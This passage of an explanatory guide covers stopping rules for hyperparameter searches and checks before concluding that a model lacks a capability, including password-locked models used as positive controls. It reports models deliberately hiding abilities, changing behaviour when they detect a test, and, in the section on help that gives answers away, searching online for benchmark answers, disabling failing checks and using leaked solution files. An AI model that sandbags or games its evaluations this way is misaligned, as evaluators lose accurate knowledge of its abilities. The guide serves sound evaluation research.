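Even a fair hyperparameter search can end in an uninformative tie. If a candidate includes the baseline as a special case, as Adam includes momentum, it can always match the baseline after enough tuning, possibly because the tuning has turned off the part of the method that is new.

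### When to stop

No number of failed trials proves that an idea can't work, so stopping has to depend on cost. Google admits that it is very hard to know when a search has been dense enough, and recommends sampling as much as one can afford. A more definite rule is to run another batch of trials only while

chance that the batch reveals a worthwhile gain × value of that gain > cost of the batch

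Each failed trial lowers the probability that a method works. Suppose a researcher gives a method a 20% chance of working, and believes that if it does, about 5% of the settings in the search space would show it. If the method works, 18 random trials have a 60% chance of finding at least one of those settings. If all 18 fail, Bayes' rule lowers the 20% to 0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8), or 9%.

| Failed batches so far | Chance that the idea works | Chance that the next batch shows it |
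|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 12% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Suppose also that a successful idea would save 5,000 hours of computing in later work. If a batch takes 200 hours, including the repeats needed to confirm a success, it is worth running only if its chance of success is above 4%, so the researcher should run two batches and then stop. If a batch takes 25 hours, the threshold is 0.5%, and four batches are worth running. If it takes 1,000 hours, the threshold is 20%, and even the first batch isn't worth running.

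These inputs are guesses, and the 5% is the weakest of them. If good settings are much rarer than that, each failure is weaker evidence against the idea, and its chance of working falls more slowly than in the table. But the next batch is also less likely to succeed, so rarity alone isn't a reason to keep going. A better reason is a specific fault in the earlier search, such as a best rate at the edge of the range or an expected-best curve that is still climbing. Correcting such a fault can raise the chance of success well above the figure in the table.

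If a researcher stops because the upper end of the interval is below any worthwhile gain, they can report that the idea doesn't help under the conditions tested. If they stop because the next batch would take too much computing, they should report the idea as undecided and give the ranges searched, the number of trials and all the scores, so that someone with more computing can continue the search.

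## Checks for a capability a model seems to lack

When a model fails a task, the tester can always write another prompt or add another tool, and the failures so far don't show how close a working set-up might be. Prompts and scaffolds have no range to sweep, unlike learning rates, where a researcher can see whether the best value lies between the lowest and highest tried.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt gets good answers from it on a representative set of questions. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't itself supply the capability. For example, a tester checking whether a model can translate single French words may ask it to act as a professional translator, but may not include a French–English dictionary in the prompt. Nobody can try every reasonable prompt,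 so the checks below, starting with the easiest, can only rule out common causes of a false negative.

### Read the failed answers

A model can fail a question by refusing it, answering in a form the scoring program can't read, getting cut off, or giving a wrong answer. Only the wrong answers are evidence about ability, but a score of 2% could result from any of these failures.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby et al., 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks using ten models. On SecEval, GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. The benchmark limited each answer to five tokens, but the service that ran the model accepts no limit below 16, so it rejected every request. The scoring program searched the error messages for answer letters and found a few correct ones by accident. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%. Reading the outputs of the first test would have shown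 that the model never received the questions.

Other models had similar trouble:

| Benchmark and model | What the outputs contained | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric, Foundation-Sec | Nothing at all for 490 of 500 questions, because of a confusing placeholder in the prompt | 1.0%, when unaffected models typically scored 91.9% |
| RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 | Text that stopped at the first line break, before any answer | 85.9 points lower |
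| RedSage-Bench, Primus-Merged | Answers that didn't exactly match the expected text | 0.3%, or 80.0% if an answer only has to begin correctly |

The last correction needed no new runs because Berriche and colleagues rescored stored answers. Unreadable answers can also inflate a score. On one CTI-Bench task, Gemma-4 gave readable answers to only two of 1,000 questions. Both were correct, and the benchmark reported 100% because it excluded the unreadable answers. Counting those as wrong gives 0.2%. After Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompt, settings and scoring, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%, so both earlier figures were badly wrong.

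Even an apparently wrong answer may be right. When at least half the models agreed on an answer that the official key marked wrong, the team flagged the question, and an automated checker compared 998 of these with authoritative sources. It found the key wrong in 238 cases and right in 653. (These were the most suspicious questions, so the error rate for whole benchmarks is presumably much lower.)

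Reading a sample of failures is usually enough to notice a common fault. If one failure in ten comes from the set-up, 30 failed answers chosen at random will include at least one such case 96% of the time. For larger collections, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends searching for typical refusal phrases and having another model scan the transcripts, with people checking a sample of that model's verdicts. For *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations by Analysing Transcripts*, the UK's AI Security Institute went through 6,390 transcripts of its own agent tests and found refusals and faulty tool use.

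### Raise the budget until the curve flattens

If the failed runs were cut off, the tester should keep doubling the budget and rerunning them until another doubling barely improves the results. The agent tests showed that the usual caps are often far too low for recent models.

McFadyen and colleagues point out that an apparent plateau may come from a cap on turns, a timeout or poor handling of long conversations, so it helps to record what ended each run. A curve that has never left zero is also flat, and a tester can't tell from it whether success would take one more doubling of the token budget or ten. Partial credit helps by measuring progress short of success. The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's long simulated exercise, has 32 milestones, so a tester with a smaller budget can at least see whether a model gets further when it has more tokens.

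McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve. Its upper end shows what a well-funded group could get from the model, and its lower end shows what someone with little money could get.

### Develop the prompts on other tasks

The next check is to improve the prompt and scaffold, which is partly a matter of skill. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (AI Security Institute, July 2025) summarises a checklist that the institute's staff use to do this more consistently.

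The first part covers experimental design. Testers choose a baseline set-up to measure improvements against, decide what kind of analysis to do, and run a small pilot. They also keep information about the final test tasks out of development, and allow for differences between the tasks they practise on and the tasks they report results for.

The second part is about sharing results. Staff write up their experiments in a common format and include what didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat it. The third covers elicitation technique. Testers fix the most glaring failures, make sure the model has suitable tools and uses them properly, and try the prompting techniques that might help, including asking the model to write out its steps. The Institute treats the more intuitive parts of this work as norms that are still developing. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance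 as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would have, so skipping them could make a model look roughly a generation older than it is.

NAAIMES suggests setting aside two to five tasks for free experimentation, then using roughly 70 to 80% of the rest for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final test, though it adds that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. Without separate test tasks, luck inflates the result. Suppose 30 prompts all have a true success rate of 20%. If a tester tries each on the same 25 tasks and luck varies independently between prompts, the best will score about 37% on average, but only about 20% on new tasks.

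If the model, using the final prompt, does well on the tuning tasks but badly on the test tasks, the prompt is probably overfit to the tuning tasks, and the low test score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

When testers compare several models, each model should get the same amount of elicitation work, but not necessarily the same prompt. NAAIMES says that scoring must always be identical. It allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find out what a model can do, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about it. Using one prompt for every model carries the same risk as using one learning rate for every model.

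### Fine-tune on a few examples

Sometimes no prompt elicits a capability because the model has learned to do something else. Greenblatt and colleagues mention an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, even though the models could give better ones. Training on a few worked examples can change such behavior directly.

Training can also teach the model something it didn't know, and then the test no longer measures the original model. Accuracy rises whether training elicits a capability or creates one, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out, so a gain doesn't show which happened. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes elicitation, which makes behaviour the model could already reach more likely, from creation, which widens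 the set of behaviours it can reach. The type of training doesn't determine which happens. Very good examples can teach the model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, and reinforcement learning may only amplify what was already there.

The number of examples a model needs helps show whether training brought out an existing ability or taught a new one. Four solved programming problems are too few to teach programming, so if accuracy jumps after four, the model already had most of the ability. If accuracy climbs slowly over thousands of examples, the model is probably learning. Improvement that spreads to other subjects also suggests existing ability. A model that gets better at geometry after training on algebra problems can't have learned the geometry from the examples. The tester can also train a much weaker model on the same examples. If it improves just as much, the examples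 probably supplied the ability.

None of these checks is conclusive. Four examples can teach a model a task that depends on one simple trick, and a general habit such as checking one's work will spread from algebra to geometry even if it is new to the model. Whether the examples revealed an ability or taught it also matters less if anyone can download the model and fine-tune it, because an ability that appears after 50 examples is then a practical concern either way.

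### Hide an ability and try to find it

A tester who has done all this and found nothing still doesn't know whether the procedure would have found anything. A positive control answers that, but it needs a model whose hidden ability is known. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training them on two kinds of example. When the prompt contained a password, the model learned to imitate a strong model, and when it didn't, to imitate a much weaker one. The score with the password gives the true ability. The researchers then tried to recover it without the password, and the success of any method can be expressed as

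share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a password-locked model scores 10% without the password and 50% with it, and elicitation raises the locked model's score to 42%, then elicitation has recovered 80% of the hidden performance.

The main experiments hid four abilities in models with about 7 billion parameters: programming, maths, explaining bugs in code, and answering the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. Fine-tuning on good examples raised the scores for programming, maths and MMLU close to those the models got when given the password. When the answers were long, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because each answer is only one letter. Fine-tuning on one subject also improved performance on others, even when each subject had its own password.

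Fine-tuning fell short in several cases. A large gap remained on explaining bugs, probably because the model couldn't imitate the style of the examples well. Training on examples from a weaker model, Llama-7B, often left the score far below the locked model's true ability, no matter how many examples were used. Greenblatt and colleagues say this result weakens the conclusions of a test in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on examples from an earlier Claude. Training on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the locked ones.

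They also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where a tester can recognise a good answer but has no examples of one. It recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining bugs. It did poorly in maths when the locked model was imitating a very weak one, because a model has to produce some correct answers before training can reinforce them. In one method, the model generated 640 answers each round and was trained on the best 64. A model that is right 5% of the time would produce about 32 correct answers per round, but one that is right 0.1% of the time would have a 53% chance of producing none.

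Greenblatt and colleagues' main experiments didn't test prompting. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) tested it on ordinary password-locked models and on a tougher kind made by circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing. Prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds on multiple-choice questions. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the tougher models, so a tester who relied on prompts would have wrongly reported that those models couldn't program. Steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, failed even on the multiple-choice questions.

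The control shows roughly how strongly a failed search suggests that a model lacks an ability. Suppose a tester thinks a new model is equally likely to have the ability or lack it. If the procedure finds the hidden ability in eight of ten locked models, then failing to find it in the new model lowers the probability that the model has it from 50% to 17%. If the procedure works on only three of ten, the probability falls only to 41%.

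These figures are optimistic, because locked models are probably easier to unlock than natural cases. The lock came from a short bout of training, so another can remove it. In a toy experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models with the lock from the start, and these needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. A model that deliberately does badly because it detects a test might be harder still. NAAIMES warns that models can change their behaviour when something in the prompt suggests an evaluation, and may do so without writing anything about it.

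Another control, which takes less work, is to run the test on a model that already has a published score on it. A much lower score suggests a fault in the set-up or a provider running a degraded version of the model.

### Help that gives the answer away

Trying harder to elicit a capability can also produce a false positive. NAAIMES lists cases in which models searched for a benchmark's answers online, disabled the checks that their programs were failing, or found solution files left in the test environment. A longer run with more tools gives a model more chances to do this.

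Testers can give answers away too. A tester who reads a failed run and then adds "check the configuration file first" to the prompt has solved part of the task for the model. Telling the model whether each guess was right can have the same effect. A scaffold can also contain most of a solution, as the harness built by hand for one ARC-AGI-3 game apparently did.

Testing on new tasks exposes much of the help a scaffold gives, since hints about particular tasks won't work there. It won't expose a scaffold that contains a general method for the whole type of task. To check for that, the tester can put a much weaker model in the same scaffold. If the weaker model's score rises as much as the original model's did, the scaffold probably accounts for a large part of the gain.

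How much help to give a model during testing depends on which error would be worse. The AI Security Institute prioritizes not underestimating dangerous abilities, so it has reason to accept a generous scaffold. A score that depended on weeks of expert preparation would mislead a company choosing a model for its staff.

### Wording a negative finding

Even careful testing can lead to a false claim if the result is described carelessly. One claim audited in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) was that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were "structurally inaccessible" for a certain task. The DeepSeek model had returned nothing in 27 logged attempts. The main suspected cause was the time limit in Sarkar's own software, but the model had since been retired, so the cause couldn't be established. It would have been accurate to say that the model returned no answer within the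 time limit. Zhipu's model had completed five runs, too few to be included. Sarkar withdrew the claim.

The number of test tasks also limits how low a success rate the test can rule out. If a model solves none of 25 tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could still be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence. With 100 tasks, the limit is about 3%. Both limits apply only to the set-up tested, and the model could exceed them with a better prompt.

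The claim "The model can't do this" is therefore nearly always too strong. Here is an invented example of a better report: "In October 2026, this version of the model solved none of 25 new tasks. It had a command line, 20 million tokens per task and the best of 30 prompts developed on 75 other tasks. Doubling the token budget from 10 million made no difference, and neither did fine-tuning on 50 examples. The same procedure recovered a hidden ability in eight of ten locked models." The report should also mention any checks the testers skipped.

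A report that a model lacks a capability should state whose effort the test represents. The AI Security Institute notes that people who might misuse a model differ in skill, knowledge and computing resources, so a week of work by two novices supports a claim about novices but hardly any claim about a well-funded team. The report should also give the test date and exact model version, because the test may soon be impossible to repeat. Four of the eight models in Sarkar's main comparison were withdrawn within ten weeks, after which people could check only the stored outputs.
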